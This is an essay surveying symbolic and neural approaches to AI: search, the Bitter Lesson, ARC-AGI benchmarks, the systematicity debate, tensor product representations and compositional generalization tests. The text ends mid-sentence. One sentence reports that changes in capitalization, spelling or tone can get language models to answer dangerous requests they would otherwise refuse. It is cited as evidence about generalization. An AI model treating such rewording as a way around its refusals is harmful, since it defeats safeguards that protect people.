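Learning clearly improved the judgement of positions, since Stockfish's developers discarded the evaluation they had spent years refining. But the strongest programs all still search. DeepMind measured the contribution of search in AlphaGo Zero, a closely related program for the board game Go. The network alone had a rating of 3,055, and with search the rating was 5,185. That is a difference of 2,130 points, and a lead of only 400 corresponds to odds of about ten to one.

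The transformer's success still depended on search, because it learned from moves that Stockfish had scored by searching. Scoring them would have taken a single processor about 24 years. The transformer may also look ahead internally. In 2024 Erik Jenner and colleagues found that the network of another chess program, Leela Chess Zero, represented good moves further ahead in the game.

### The bitter lesson

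In his 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson*, Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, concluded from cases like these that "general methods that leverage computation are ultimately the most effective". In his account, researchers build their own understanding of a task into a program, which is satisfying and helps at first. Progress then levels off, and a method that makes better use of cheaper computing overtakes theirs. The lesson is bitter because the losing methods are the ones researchers found most insightful. His examples were chess, Go, speech recognition and vision.

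An obvious objection is that search is a classical symbolic method. Gary Marcus had made a similar point about AlphaZero, whose tree search came from its designers rather than from training. This is a good objection to reading the essay as a victory for neural networks, but not to Sutton's own claim, because he named search and learning as the two methods that keep improving with more computing. He also counted Deep Blue as support for his claim. That is only partly fair, because Deep Blue used 8,000 hand-designed features, though it did beat programs that relied on more chess knowledge and less search.

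The roboticist Rodney Brooks replied that people were still building in knowledge, but had moved it into the design of the network. For example, AlexNet's designers knew that an edge looks the same wherever it appears, so the network's first layer slides small filters across the image instead of learning separately what an edge looks like in every position. Each filter covers 11 by 11 pixels in three colours and so needs 363 weights, while a unit connected to the whole image would need about 150,000.

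In 2020 Alexey Dosovitskiy and colleagues at Google tested how much this knowledge matters. They cut images into square patches and gave them to a transformer, which has very little built-in information about images. When they trained it on ImageNet alone, it did worse than comparable networks with sliding filters. When they trained it on about 300 million images first, it did better. These results support a more precise answer than either essay gave, which is that built-in knowledge can stand in for data, so it helps most when data are scarce and can become a handicap when they are plentiful.

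Stockfish fits this answer too. Its programmers stopped relying on their own judgement of positions once they could generate as many scored positions as they liked. Its search still follows many rules written by people, such as which moves to search less deeply, but the project keeps a change only if it does well in thousands of test games.

In *The Changing Role of Symbolic Methods in Artificial Intelligence*, Sun (2026) argues that the pattern arises because symbols simplify the world so that a system with little computing power can reason about it. A traffic light, for example, reduces a junction to one of three colours. Cars that could track every other vehicle would not need the light, and Sun expects explicit reasoning to matter less as models of the world become richer. Sun reports no experiments to test this argument. AlphaZero supports it, since a better network needed a thousandth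 of the search. Stockfish is harder to reconcile with it, because its developers combined a better evaluation with as much search as before.

### Data and energy

The essay says little about cost. Griffiths and colleagues cite estimates that a person learns language from about 10 million to 100 million words, whereas language models train on trillions. In 2024 Meta trained Llama 3.1 on more than 15 trillion tokens. If a token is three-quarters of a word, that is about 11 trillion words, or between 110,000 and 1.1 million times as many as a person needs. Models trained on only as many words as a child learns from have much weaker language skills.

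Griffiths and colleagues attribute the gap to inductive biases, the assumptions that lead a learner to prefer one explanation to another. A learner told that "1,2 -> 3" is valid may guess that "3,4 -> 5" is valid too, because the numbers count upwards. Another may guess "3,4 -> 3", because it shares symbols with the example. Both guesses fit the evidence. Babies seem to be born with useful biases, such as a readiness to track objects and look for causes, while a network with random weights has to acquire them from data.

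The comparison with children somewhat understates how well the models learn from data. Children also learn by seeing, touching and getting answers to questions, and they don't learn contract law and forty programming languages. Training also changes a network's biases, and a trained language model can often learn a new task from a handful of examples in its prompt. Part of the benefit of training on trillions of words is therefore faster learning later.

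The energy gap is smaller but still large. Meta reported that training the largest version of Llama 3.1 took about 31 million hours of computing on chips rated at 700 watts each, which comes to about 21.6 million kilowatt-hours. A human brain runs on about 20 watts and uses about 3,500 kilowatt-hours in its first twenty years, roughly a six-thousandth as much. But millions of people can use the trained model, which spreads the training energy across many users.

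In a 2026 experiment at Tufts University, Timothy Duggan and colleagues tested simulated robots on the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle that involves moving a stack of pieces one at a time while following a rule about their order. The best network that turned camera images directly into movements succeeded in 34% of trials with three blocks. A system that combined a symbolic planner with learned control of the arm succeeded in 95%. Training the networks used nearly a hundred times as much energy as training the combined system. The puzzle suits a planner unusually well because it has a few exact rules, so a robot tidying a kitchen would gain less from one.

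### Program induction

The planner saved energy because a few explicit rules covered every case. Program induction tries to get the same economy without hand-written rules by searching for a short program that accounts for the examples. The program has to be short because a long enough one could list the examples without predicting the next case.

Length can be measured in bits. Suppose that three examples each show a grid of 100 cells before and after some change, and each cell has one of ten colours. Writing out the three "after" grids directly takes about 1,000 bits. Suppose also that programs consist of instructions from a list of 64, so that each instruction costs 6 bits:

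- A program of four instructions gets every cell right. It costs 24 bits.
- A program of three instructions gets five cells wrong. It costs 18 bits plus about 58 bits for corrections, since each correction must give a position and a colour. The total is 76 bits.

The first program is the better explanation, even though it is longer than the second. Probability theory also supports the method. If each extra bit makes a program half as likely before the examples are seen, and each bit of correction makes the examples half as likely given the program, then the explanation with the fewest total bits is also the most probable.

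Brenden Lake, Ruslan Salakhutdinov and Joshua Tenenbaum applied this idea to handwriting in 2015 with a system called Bayesian program learning. They built in the knowledge that a character consists of pen strokes, that strokes consist of simpler parts, and that one stroke may start at the end or in the middle of another. The system learned from drawings of 30 alphabets which parts and arrangements are common. When it was shown one image of an unfamiliar character, it searched for the most probable sequence of pen movements that could have produced it.

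In the main test, people and programs saw one example of a new character and had to find the same character, in another person's handwriting, among 20 images. The system was wrong 3.3% of the time, people 4.5%, and the best neural network in the study 8.0%. The system could also draw new versions of a character, which human judges could barely distinguish from people's drawings.

In 2017 Pranav Shyam and colleagues reported an error rate of 1.5% for a network with no built-in knowledge of pen strokes. Program induction's advantage in accuracy therefore lasted about two years, although its programs still described how a person might draw the character, which the network's answers did not. The program-induction system could learn from few examples because its designers had built in knowledge of pen strokes, which would not help it recognize dogs.

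### The ARC-AGI puzzles

In 2019 François Chollet, then an engineer at Google, designed ARC-AGI, a test that gives a program neither much data nor ready-made rules. Each puzzle usually shows two to six pairs of coloured grids. The solver has to work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. In a simple puzzle, the rule might be that every blue square falls until it lands on something. In a harder one, it might be that only shapes with a hole fall, and that each takes the colour of whatever it lands on.

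Every ARC-AGI puzzle has its own rule, so nobody can write the rules in advance. The puzzles all draw on ideas nearly everyone has, such as counting, movement and sameness. ARC-AGI-2, the 2025 version, left out puzzles that a program could solve by brute-force search, and most of its puzzles combine two or more rules.

Many people expected networks to fail at this. In October 2024, Knoop and Chollet argued in *How to Beat ARC-AGI by Combining Deep Learning and Program Synthesis* that deep learning was not enough and that a solution would have to generate programs. Two months later, a preview of OpenAI's o3 model scored 76% on the original puzzles for an estimated $200 per task, or 88% for about $20,000 per task, according to *ARC-AGI-2* (2025).

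*Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* (Case and Danger, 2026) presents AlexNot, a system with no neural network. AlexNot uses evolutionary search to find programs that compress a puzzle's examples, and hand-written pattern-matchers for basic ideas direct the search towards promising programs. It scored 13.33% on the public ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, the equivalent of 16 out of 120, using 30 seconds of processor time per puzzle. Each puzzle costs $0.000035 to run, so the whole set costs less than half a cent.

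Case and Danger compare this score with the top three entries in the 2025 contest, which *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) lists at 24.03%, 16.53% and 12.64%. But those entries faced hidden puzzles. ARC Prize (2025), the foundation that runs the tests, describes three sets of 120 puzzles: one public, one "semi-private" set that some outside companies may have seen, and one fully private. Anyone can study the public set while building a program, so AlexNot's score is probably a little higher than it would be on hidden puzzles. Combining AlexNot with NVARC, the neural winner of 2025, gave a stronger result of 31.53% on the contest's hidden puzzles. NVIDIA had reported 27.64% for NVARC alone on the same leaderboard, so AlexNot added about four points at almost no cost.

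Language models have since moved far ahead in accuracy. ARC Prize's *Results* gives GPT-6.2 a score of 95.8% on ARC-AGI-2 in November 2026, followed by Gemini 4 Carbon with 94.2% and Claude Fable 5.2 with 93.8%. The table below compares systems whose costs are known. ARC Prize published the costs of the three entries from December 2025 and of Claude Opus 4.8, the last in *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3*.

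| System | ARC-AGI-2 score | Puzzles | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNot, 2026 | 13.33% | public | $0.000035 |
| NVARC, December 2025 | 24% | private | $0.20 |
| Claude Opus 4.5, December 2025 | 37.6% | semi-private | $2.20 |
| Gemini 3 Pro with repeated refinement, December 2025 | 54% | semi-private | $30 |
| Claude Opus 4.8, 2026 | 72.08% | semi-private | $2.74 |

Opus 4.8 cost almost 80,000 times as much per task as AlexNot, and about 14,000 times as much per correct answer. AlexNot is much cheaper for the puzzles it can solve, but it has not yet solved the other 87%.

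Networks do not have to be expensive, however. In *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents*, Vakde trained a small transformer from scratch in an hour and a half on one graphics card. It scored 44% on the original puzzles and 7% on ARC-AGI-2. Faisal (2026) reports in *ARC Prize 2026* that a network with 76 million weights and no earlier training reached 35.69% in the 2026 contest, which Yi-Chia Chen won with 91.25% on the private puzzles. Contest entries run offline on limited hardware. In *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents*, Frieder (2026) describes one that scored 87.22% using four modest graphics chips for twelve hours, or about 12 minutes on one chip for each of the contest's 240 hidden puzzles. A year earlier, entries under the same cost limits had reached 24%.

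Frieder's entry consists of copies of a language model that write programs to transform the grids, test them on the examples and revise them. This is program induction, with a trained network proposing the programs instead of AlexNot's evolutionary search. Knoop and Chollet correctly predicted that generating programs would be a good way to solve the puzzles, but they were wrong if they thought this required a departure from large trained networks.

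Human and AI scores remain hard to compare. *ARC-AGI-2 human baseline surpassed (updated)* explains that a human score of 100% on ARC-AGI-2 means that at least two of the nine or ten people who tried each task solved at least part of it, not that a typical person solves every task.

ARC-AGI-3, released in 2026, allows a better comparison because it measures how much experience a player needs. Its small games come with no instructions, so players have to discover the rules and the goal by acting. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model scored 99.9%, at a cost of $18,817, when it could keep its hidden reasoning from one move to the next. When it could keep only the notes it chose to write, its best score was 62.7%, at a cost of $26,098. These notes were often symbolic. The model invented a shorthand for each game and wrote plans such as "extend8 to3; retract10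 to2".

With its reasoning preserved, Astra at its highest setting finished 96% of levels in fewer actions than the median person who completed them. So a model that needed vastly more text than any human to learn language could then learn an unfamiliar game from less experience than most people. The 99.9% run cost about $342 per game across the 55 hidden games. ARC Prize paid its human players about $13 per game they attempted, plus $5 for each one they finished, and it calculated that the electricity to run a brain for one game would cost less than a tenth of a cent. The electricity figure exaggerates the gap, because the price of a model also covers chips, staff and profit. The players' pay is a fairer comparison, and by that measure the model cost about twenty times as much as a person.

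## Can neural networks handle new combinations of familiar parts?

Most ARC-AGI puzzles combine familiar ideas in new ways. Handling new combinations of familiar parts correctly is called compositional generalization. Symbolic systems do it by design, since a rule about parents applies to any parents. For decades, critics argued that neural networks could not do it, or could do it only by copying the design of a symbolic system.

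### The past-tense dispute

The dispute began with a network for forming the past tense of English verbs, which David Rumelhart and James McClelland published in 1986. It had 460 input units for features of a verb's sound, 460 output units for the same features, and no hidden units. Rumelhart and McClelland gave it no rule for adding "-ed" and no list of exceptions. Training started with ten common verbs, most of them irregular, and then added 410 more, about four-fifths of them regular.

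Children often say "came" at first, then "comed" for a while, then "came" again. The network went through a similar sequence. When regular verbs were added to its training, its answers for irregular verbs shifted towards forms like "comed" and then recovered. Rumelhart and McClelland concluded that a child could behave as if following a rule without having one.

In 1988 the psychologist Steven Pinker and the linguist Alan Prince analyzed the network's errors. It had failed on about a third of 72 unfamiliar regular verbs. It gave "membled" as the past tense of "mail" and "toureder" as that of "tour", and it produced no clear answer for "jump" and "pump". People can add "-ed" to any verb, however odd it sounds, because the verb is a variable in the rule. The network had learned only which sounds go with which, so it had little basis for forming the past tense of a verb that did not resemble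 those in its training.

Pinker and Prince also pointed out that "ring" and "wring" sound the same, so the network had to give them the same past tense, although people say "rang" and "wrung". They argued that the network made errors in a childlike sequence because the researchers suddenly added 410 verbs to its training, a jump that children do not experience.

Some of these faults were specific to one early design. In 2018 Christo Kirov and Ryan Cotterell trained a more modern network with hidden layers, and it formed nearly all unfamiliar regular past tenses correctly. It is less clear whether such networks resemble people. In 2019 Maria Corkery and colleagues compared the same kind of network's choices for invented verbs with people's choices. The match was weak and varied from one training run to the next.

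### The argument from systematicity

Pinker and Prince criticized one network. In the same year, Fodor and Pylyshyn, in *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture*, argued that the whole approach was wrong as a theory of thinking. Their argument has four steps:

1. Thought is systematic. Anyone who can think that John loves the girl can also think that the girl loves John.
2. Symbol systems explain this. Both thoughts consist of the same parts, and the same rule puts them together, so a mind that can build one can build the other.
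3. Networks without structured representations do not explain it. If one unit stands for "John loves the girl" and another for "the girl loves John", the two have no parts in common, and a network could easily have one without the other.
4. A network could represent the parts and combine them by rule. But then it is a symbol system built out of units, and it tells us about the mind's hardware rather than offering a rival theory of thinking.

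To support the first step, they compared knowing a language with memorizing a phrase book. A tourist can learn the phrase for "Granny's cat is on Uncle Arthur's mat" without knowing how to say that Uncle Arthur's cat is on Granny's mat, but any native speaker who can say one can say the other. They expected the same of animals. It would be strange if someone could train an animal to pick the picture in which the square is larger than the triangle, but never the one in which the triangle is larger.

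Human inference is systematic too. People who can conclude that John went to the store from "John and Mary went to the store" can also conclude it from "John, Mary and Susan went to the store." A network with a separate unit for each premise could make this inference from lists of two and four people but not three.

Fodor and Pylyshyn foresaw the reply that researchers could build only systematic networks, adding a unit for "the girl loves John" whenever they added one for "John loves the girl". They answered that this describes systematicity without explaining it, because a theory has to include a mechanism that makes all minds systematic. The only such mechanism they knew of was a symbol system.

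Symbolic theories also have trouble meeting this standard. Someone could write a symbolic grammar in which "John" can only be a subject and "the girl" only an object. It would produce "John loves the girl" but not "the girl loves John." Symbols therefore make systematic thought possible but do not guarantee it, so a symbolic theory also has to explain why minds have a grammar that makes thought systematic.

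Chater and Oaksford (1990), in *Autonomy, implementation and cognitive architecture*, objected that the third step assumed network researchers avoided structured representations, when many were trying to build them. The fourth step then became the main point of disagreement. Smolensky's view that rules only approximate what networks do offers a way to answer it. A network is more than hardware for the rules if it mostly behaves as they predict but departs from them in ways that only its numerical values explain.

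### McCarthy's objection

John McCarthy raised a more practical problem in *Epistemological Challenges for Connectionism* (McCarthy, 1987), a commentary on Smolensky's paper. The networks he had seen described a single object by listing its properties. One of them, by Rumelhart, Smolensky and others, recognized types of room from facts such as whether the room contained a stove. But a butler's pantry is the room between the kitchen and the dining room. To recognize one, a network needs to represent how several rooms are related, and McCarthy thought that this might require building an entirely new network. In logic, a programmer would add one formula:

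If between(X, kitchen, dining-room), then pantry(X)

McCarthy called the ability to take in such additions "elaboration tolerance". His other example was NETtalk, the network that learned to pronounce English. An English speaker who is told that in Chinese names Q sounds like "ch" and X like "sh" can use this at once when reading aloud. That cannot involve slowly adjusting thousands of connections, which was the only way NETtalk could learn.

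The objection was fair to most networks of the time, but not all. Hinton's family-tree network handled relations between two people, but only in one fixed form. McCarthy asked Smolensky what the inputs and outputs would be for a network that could identify every room in a house.

### Tensor product representations

Smolensky published a general answer in 1990. McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, a paper of which he is a co-author, explain the problem with the sentences "dogs chase cats" and "cats chase dogs". Suppose that each noun has a vector of two numbers:

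dogs = (1, 2), cats = (3, 1)

The simplest way to represent a sentence is to add its words' vectors. Without the verb, which is the same in both sentences, the sums are (1, 2) + (3, 1) and (3, 1) + (1, 2). Both equal (4, 3), so the sum does not show who is chasing whom.

A tensor product representation gives each position a vector as well:

subject = (2, 1), object = (1, 1)

To bind a word to a position, the network multiplies each number in the word's vector by each number in the position's vector. If the vector for "dogs" is (1, 2) and the vector for the subject position is (2, 1), the products are 1 × 2, 1 × 1, 2 × 2 and 2 × 1, or (2, 1, 4, 2). For a sentence with two bound words, the network adds the two bindings to get the code for the sentence.

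| | Dogs chase cats | Cats chase dogs |
|---|---|---|
| Subject binding | (2, 1, 4, 2) | (6, 3, 2, 1) |
| Object binding | (3, 3, 1, 1) | (1, 1, 2, 2) |
| Sum | (5, 4, 5, 3) | (7, 4, 4, 3) |

The two sentences now have different codes, and the network can recover the words from them, which is called unbinding. To find the subject, the network subtracts the second number from the first and the fourth from the third. For "dogs chase cats", this gives 5 − 4 = 1 and 5 − 3 = 2, which is the vector for dogs. For "cats chase dogs", it gives 7 − 4 = 3 and 4 − 3 = 1, which is the vector for cats.

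The subtraction works because it turns the subject's position vector into 2 − 1 = 1 and the object's into 1 − 1 = 0, which keeps one copy of the subject and cancels the object. To find the object, the network multiplies the first number of each pair by −1 and the second by 2, then adds the results. For "dogs chase cats", that gives −5 + 8 = 3 and −5 + 6 = 1, the numbers that represent cats.

The general formula is

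representation = Σᵢ fᵢ ⊗ rᵢ

where fᵢ is the vector of an element, rᵢ is the vector of its position, and ⊗ means multiplying every number in one by every number in the other. Unbinding is exact as long as no position's vector is a weighted sum of the others. Only two positions can meet this condition with vectors of two numbers, so adding the verb would take position vectors of at least three. If the position vectors overlap more than this, unbinding returns something close to the right word, and a network may confuse similar words.

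This answers the third step of Fodor and Pylyshyn's argument. The same vectors and multiplication produce both sentences, so a system that can encode one can encode the other. This also suggests an answer to McCarthy, since a network could bind "kitchen" and "dining room" to the positions on either side of an unknown room.

A network could instead give "dogs as subject" and "dogs as object" separate, unrelated vectors. Fodor and Pylyshyn had already rejected this approach because a system could then represent one without being able to represent the other. It would also need a vector for every pairing of word and position, or a million vectors for 50,000 words and 20 positions. Tensor products need only 50,020 vectors, but they produce large sentence codes. With 300 numbers per word and 20 per position, each sentence takes 6,000 numbers, and putting one sentence inside another multiplies that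 by 20 again.

Fodor and Brian McLaughlin replied in 1990 that a tensor product does not really contain its parts. A stored symbol structure contains its symbols, but no piece of (5, 4, 5, 3) is the vector for dogs, so they thought that "dogs" could not have any effect. This reply is weak, because unbinding is a weighted sum, with weights of 1 and −1, and ordinary units compute weighted sums. Units later in the network can therefore respond to the subject, whatever it is.

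They were on firmer ground in pointing out that networks do not have to use tensor products. Smolensky had shown that a designer could build a systematic network, which left open whether training would produce one. *On being systematically connectionist* (1994) noted that researchers had offered quite a number of networks as answers to the challenge, but that it was generally unclear whether they met it. (McCoy and colleagues now report that many trained networks arrive at codes close to tensor products on their own.)

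### SCAN and COGS

To test whether training makes a network systematic, researchers need to control what it sees. Lake and Baroni's *Generalization without Systematicity* (2017) introduced SCAN, a set of 20,910 commands built from 13 words. The network must translate each command into a series of actions. For example, "jump thrice" becomes JUMP JUMP JUMP, and "jump opposite left and walk thrice" becomes LTURN LTURN JUMP WALK WALK WALK.

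They trained recurrent networks, which read a command one word at a time, in 180 different configurations. The table gives the best configuration's average score on each test.

| Test | What the training included | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| Random new commands | 80% of all commands | 99.8% |
| New uses of "turn left" | "turn left" alone, and other commands in full | 90.3% |
| Longer action sequences | every command needing up to 22 actions | 20.8% |
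| New uses of "jump" | "jump" alone, and other commands in full | 1.2% |

On random commands, one configuration got about 93% right after seeing only 4% of the commands, so the networks did not just memorize. But a person who knows "walk", "walk twice" and "jump" should understand "jump twice", and the networks almost never did. They had seen the action JUMP only by itself. They did better with "turn left" because its action, LTURN, also occurs in commands such as "walk left", so they had seen it in many sequences.

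Accuracy improved gradually with more examples. After training on 8 commands that combined "jump" with other words, a network got 38.3% of the rest right, and after 32 it got 88.4%. A learner that had found the rule would have gone straight to a perfect score. One network could carry out "jump right and turn left twice" but not the shorter "jump right and turn left".

SCAN is a very small language, and *Jump to better conclusions* (2018) objected that overly simple models could do well on it without compositional generalization. Kim and Linzen (2020), in *COGS*, moved closer to English. Their networks read a sentence and write its meaning as a logical formula. "A cat smiled" becomes

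cat(x₁) AND smile.agent(x₂, x₁)

which states that there is a cat and that it is the one smiling. In training, "hedgehog" appears only as a subject, as in "A hedgehog ate the cake". The test includes "The baby liked the hedgehog". There are 21 kinds of gap like this, with 1,000 test sentences for each.

On new sentences without such gaps, the networks scored 96% to 99%. On sentences with the gaps, a transformer averaged 35%, and two recurrent networks averaged 32% and 16%. Scores for the same design varied widely with the random starting weights. A transformer with five times as many weights did no better.

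Eighteen of the 21 cases put a familiar word in a familiar kind of sentence. The other three require a new sentence structure, and the networks scored almost zero on them. For instance, the networks had seen phrases like "the cake on the plate" only as objects and failed when one was the subject. They had also seen clauses nested up to two deep, as in "Emma said that Noah knew that the cat danced", and failed at three or more, although people can follow three to five levels.

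The scores partly reflect the form of the answers. *ReCOGS* (2023) argues that incidental details of the formulas strongly affect how well networks do on a test meant to measure whether they grasp meaning. One such detail might be the numbering of the variables, which follows the position of each word. But Kim and Linzen found that wrong numbers alone accounted for only 0.5% of the errors on nested clauses, and that in 90.3% the network had stopped writing too early.

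*Compositional Generalization Requires Compositional Parsers* (2022) makes the opposite complaint, that the 18 word-based cases are too easy because they only require filling in fixed templates. Later results support this. A better-trained transformer reached about 94% accuracy on these cases in 2023, whereas Kim and Linzen's average of 35% across all 21 cases implies only about 41% on them. The three structural cases are therefore more informative.

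### Practice at combining

Both tests assumed that people would do well, but neither included any people. Lake and Baroni (2023), in *Human-like systematic generalization through a meta-learning neural network*, gave the same task to people and a network. It used made-up words whose meanings were coloured circles or ways of arranging them:

- "Dax" means a red circle, "wif" a green one and "lug" a blue one.
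- "Fep" repeats the circle before it three times, so "dax fep" means red, red, red.
- "Blicket" puts the circle after it between two copies of the circle before it, so "wif blicket dax" means green, red, green.
- "Kiki" swaps whatever comes before and after it, so "dax kiki lug" means blue, red.

The 25 participants had to infer these meanings from 14 examples and use them to interpret 10 new instructions, such as "wif blicket dax kiki lug", which means blue, green, red, green.

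The network was a standard transformer with about 1.4 million weights. It was trained by meta-learning, which means practising on many small learning tasks to get better at learning. In each of 100,000 tasks, the words had new meanings and followed new rules. The network received some examples and a new instruction, and backpropagation adjusted its weights according to its answer. Memorizing what "dax" meant was useless, because it would mean something else in the next task. During the final test the weights stayed fixed, so the network had to learn the words from the examples it was given.

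| | People | Network |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 80.7% | 82.4% |
| Correct when the answer was longer than any example | 72.5% | 77.8% |
| Errors that turned each word into one circle | 24.4% | 56.3% |

The close match in accuracy is less striking because Lake and Baroni deliberately mixed human-like mistakes into the training answers, at about the rate people make them. The network's figures also come from the most systematic of ten training runs. That network got everything right when it always gave its most probable answer. This result is stronger because it shows that an ordinary network can learn to combine new words perfectly without built-in symbolic machinery.

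The experiment also does not show that people think the way the network works. A symbolic model given the correct rules and built to make human-like mistakes predicted people's answers equally well. The network did better on a second task, in which 29 people guessed the meanings of instructions without any examples. But its training had included other participants' guesses, while the symbolic model used only three fixed tendencies.

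A variant of the method nearly solved the word-based parts of the older tests. Lake and Baroni shuffled the meanings of words between tasks, so the network had to look up what "jump" meant each time.

| Test | Errors with ordinary training | Errors with meta-learning |
|---|---|---|
| SCAN, new uses of "jump" | 99.27% | 0.22% |
| SCAN, new uses of "around right" | 51.13% | 0.04% |
| COGS, 18 word-based cases | 6.08% | 0.87% |

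The meta-trained network still got everything wrong on SCAN's longer sequences and the three structural cases in COGS. Practice with new words had taught it to handle new words, but not to handle longer or more deeply nested sentences. Lake and Baroni concluded that the method works only when a new task resembles those the network has practised on.

They presented the study as a successful answer to Fodor and Pylyshyn. It does supply a mechanism for making networks systematic, namely training that rewards systematicity. But it doesn't show that networks have to be systematic, because the same transformer failed with ordinary training. Someone also had to choose tasks that required systematicity.

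### Large language models

Language models get similar practice without anyone planning it, because each document has its own names, terms and notation, and predicting the next word requires using them correctly. Unlike NETtalk, they are elaboration tolerant. A user can tell a model how to pronounce Q and X in Chinese names, and it can apply the rule in its next sentence with no change to its weights.

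Early results on the formal tests were mixed. In 2022 Denny Zhou and colleagues showed an OpenAI model 14 examples of how to break SCAN commands into simpler ones and solve those in order. The model then scored 99.7% on the test of longer sequences, where Lake and Baroni's best recurrent network had scored 20.8%. Some of this improvement came from the people who wrote the examples, which showed the model how to divide up the problem. A year later, Lake and Baroni's preliminary tests suggested that systematicity was still a challenge for GPT-4, or at least an open question.

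In 2025 Florian Redhardt and colleagues found that larger networks and more data do lead to compositional generalization if the training examples cover enough of the possible combinations. This helps explain why a bigger transformer did no better on COGS, where the training data had the same gaps as before. *Representational Homomorphism Predicts and Improves Compositional Generalization In Transformer Language Model* (2026) measures how close a network's representations of combinations come to a homomorphism, in which the code for a whole depends in a fixed way on the codes for its parts, as in a tensor product. The paper reports that models closer to a homomorphism generalize better, and that adding the measure to the training objective improves generalization.

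The best evidence that current models can handle new combinations is the success of the leading ones on ARC-AGI-2, where most puzzles need a new combination of rules. Puzzles outside ARC-AGI-2's public set are much less likely to have appeared in a model's training text than SCAN and COGS, which have been public for years.

### Do networks now match people?

Griffiths and colleagues claim that networks are about as good as people at combining familiar parts when both are judged by the same standards. They point out that even GPT-2, a language model from 2019, did more than copy, since about 67% of its sentences had a grammatical structure that appeared nowhere in its training data. Newer models can write a Shakespearean poem that proves there are infinitely many prime numbers.

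Networks and people should be judged by the same standards because people aren't perfectly systematic either. Lake and Baroni's participants got about a fifth of the answers wrong. Fodor and Pylyshyn attributed such failures to limits of memory and attention rather than of knowledge, noting that people often do better with pencil and paper. Networks deserve the same allowance, and Zhou's model also did far better when it wrote out its steps.

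Some failures don't fit that explanation. Griffiths and colleagues note that changes in capitalization, spelling or tone can lead language models to answer dangerous requests they would otherwise refuse. Image generators sometimes give a property to the wrong object, which is the same kind of mistake as confusing who chases whom. In 2023 Lukas Berglund and colleagues found that GPT-4 answered 79% of questions like "Who is Tom Cruise's mother?" but only 33% of the reverse questions, which named the parent and asked for the child. A database that stores parent(Mary Lee Pfeiffer, Tom Cruise) can answer both kinds of question.

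The last example is weaker evidence against networks than it seems. Models could usually answer the reverse question when the fact was in the prompt, so they could represent the fact but could not retrieve it from their weights. People's recall also depends on direction, which is why reciting the alphabet backwards is hard. Griffiths and colleagues accept that a gap remains but consider it smaller than ever. Their claim is convincing for ordinary language and for tasks like the one with coloured circles, but less so where a trivial change in wording alters a model's answer.

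Another objection is that networks owe their success to symbol users. People wrote most of what language models learn from, and a program with explicit grammars generated the tasks for meta-learning. But the ability to handle new combinations is no less real for being learned from symbol users, who also teach children language.

The objection matters more when asking where systematic thought comes from. Fodor and Pylyshyn asked how nature produces only systematic minds. Training on the output of other systematic minds cannot be the whole answer, because the first such minds had no others to learn from. Griffiths and colleagues add that networks trained on video recorded from a child's point of view do not yet have strong symbolic abilities.

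## Do trained networks contain symbols?

Researchers have to examine the vectors inside a network to find out whether ordinary training has given it symbolic structure. The network's answers are not enough, because it might answer correctly without storing anything that corresponds to a subject or an object.

The weakest useful evidence that a network contains symbols is that researchers can decode a structure from its vectors, for instance by training a program to recover the subject of a sentence. This evidence is weak because a vector can contain information that the network never uses. Stronger evidence is that researchers can edit the structure in the vectors, say by replacing the subject with another word, and the network then responds as it would to the edited sentence. Even then, the network might have a separate, unrelated code for every pairing of word and role, such as one for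 "dogs as subject" and another for "dogs as object". To rule this out, researchers must show that a description they worked out from some pairings also holds for pairings they left out.

### An equation in place of the network

McCoy and colleagues applied all three tests using a method called DISCOVER, which tries to reproduce a network's vectors with the equation

vector = W(Σᵢ fᵢ ⊗ rᵢ) + b

The sum is a tensor product representation of elements (fillers) in their positions (roles). A network could store the same structure in different coordinates, so W stretches and rotates the sum and b shifts it.

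The simplest case is a small network that reverses lists of letters, turning Q M Z into Z M Q. Its first half, the encoder, compresses the list into one vector, and its second half, the decoder, writes the output from that vector. DISCOVER works on it as follows:

1. The researchers choose a set of roles, such as "first" and "second".
2. Training adjusts the equation's filler vectors, role vectors, W and b until its results are as close as possible to the encoder's vectors.
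3. The researchers disconnect the encoder and give the decoder the equation's vectors for new lists.
4. If the decoder still writes the correct output, the equation has captured what the decoder needs.

The method fails when the roles are wrong. The table shows five ways of assigning roles for the network that reversed lists of up to six letters.

| Roles based on | Role of M in Q M Z C | Number of roles | Result |
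|---|---|---|---|
| Both ends of the list | second from left, third from right | 21 | at least 99.98% correct in all ten networks |
| Right end | third from right | 6 | nearly as good |
| Left end | second from left | 6 | poor |
| Neighbouring letters | between Q and Z | 729 | worse than both ends |
| Nothing | present | 1 | very poor |

The equation did worse with 729 roles than with 21, even though more roles give it more numbers to adjust, so the extra numbers do not explain its success. McCoy and colleagues repeated the test with four types of network and three tasks (copying, reversing, and alternating letters from the two ends). With roles based on both ends, the average was 97.3% in the worst of the twelve cases and above 99% in the others. When they trained networks to sort letters alphabetically, so that the original order no longer mattered, the equation without positions worked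 well. This shows that the networks encode order only when the task requires it.

### Seven language models

A language model has no single vector for a sentence, so McCoy and colleagues used the vector for the full stop, where the model has first read the whole sentence. They studied seven models, from GPT-2-XL to Gemma-3-27b, and trained a separate network to reconstruct the sentence from that vector. They then gave this network the equation's vectors. For sentences such as "The spy helped the poet", the network made no mistakes for any of the seven models. For lists of nouns, it was about as accurate as with the models' own vectors.

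The separate network shows what the full stop's vector contains, but not whether the language model uses it. The researchers therefore tested one model, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20b, more thoroughly, using over 3,000 hours on high-end graphics chips. They gave it six tasks: short arithmetic problems, syllogisms, predicting the output of a few lines of code, and three ways of rewriting a sentence (in the passive, in the present tense or as a question). For each problem, they replaced the model's vectors for the whole input, in all 25 layers, with the results of the equation. GPT-OSS then wrote its answer from the replacement vectors.

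The best roles were specific to the task, such as "adjective describing the object" or "second letter in the list x". With these roles, the model's accuracy stayed within 2.4 percentage points of normal on every task. GPT-OSS still used its own weights to produce the answer, so the equation describes how the model stores a problem but doesn't explain how it solves one.

### Editing one part

If a vector is a sum of pairings, it should be possible to subtract one and add another. The earlier code for "dogs chase cats" was (5, 4, 5, 3), which included (2, 1, 4, 2) for dogs as the subject. The code for cats as the subject was (6, 3, 2, 1). Exchanging them gives

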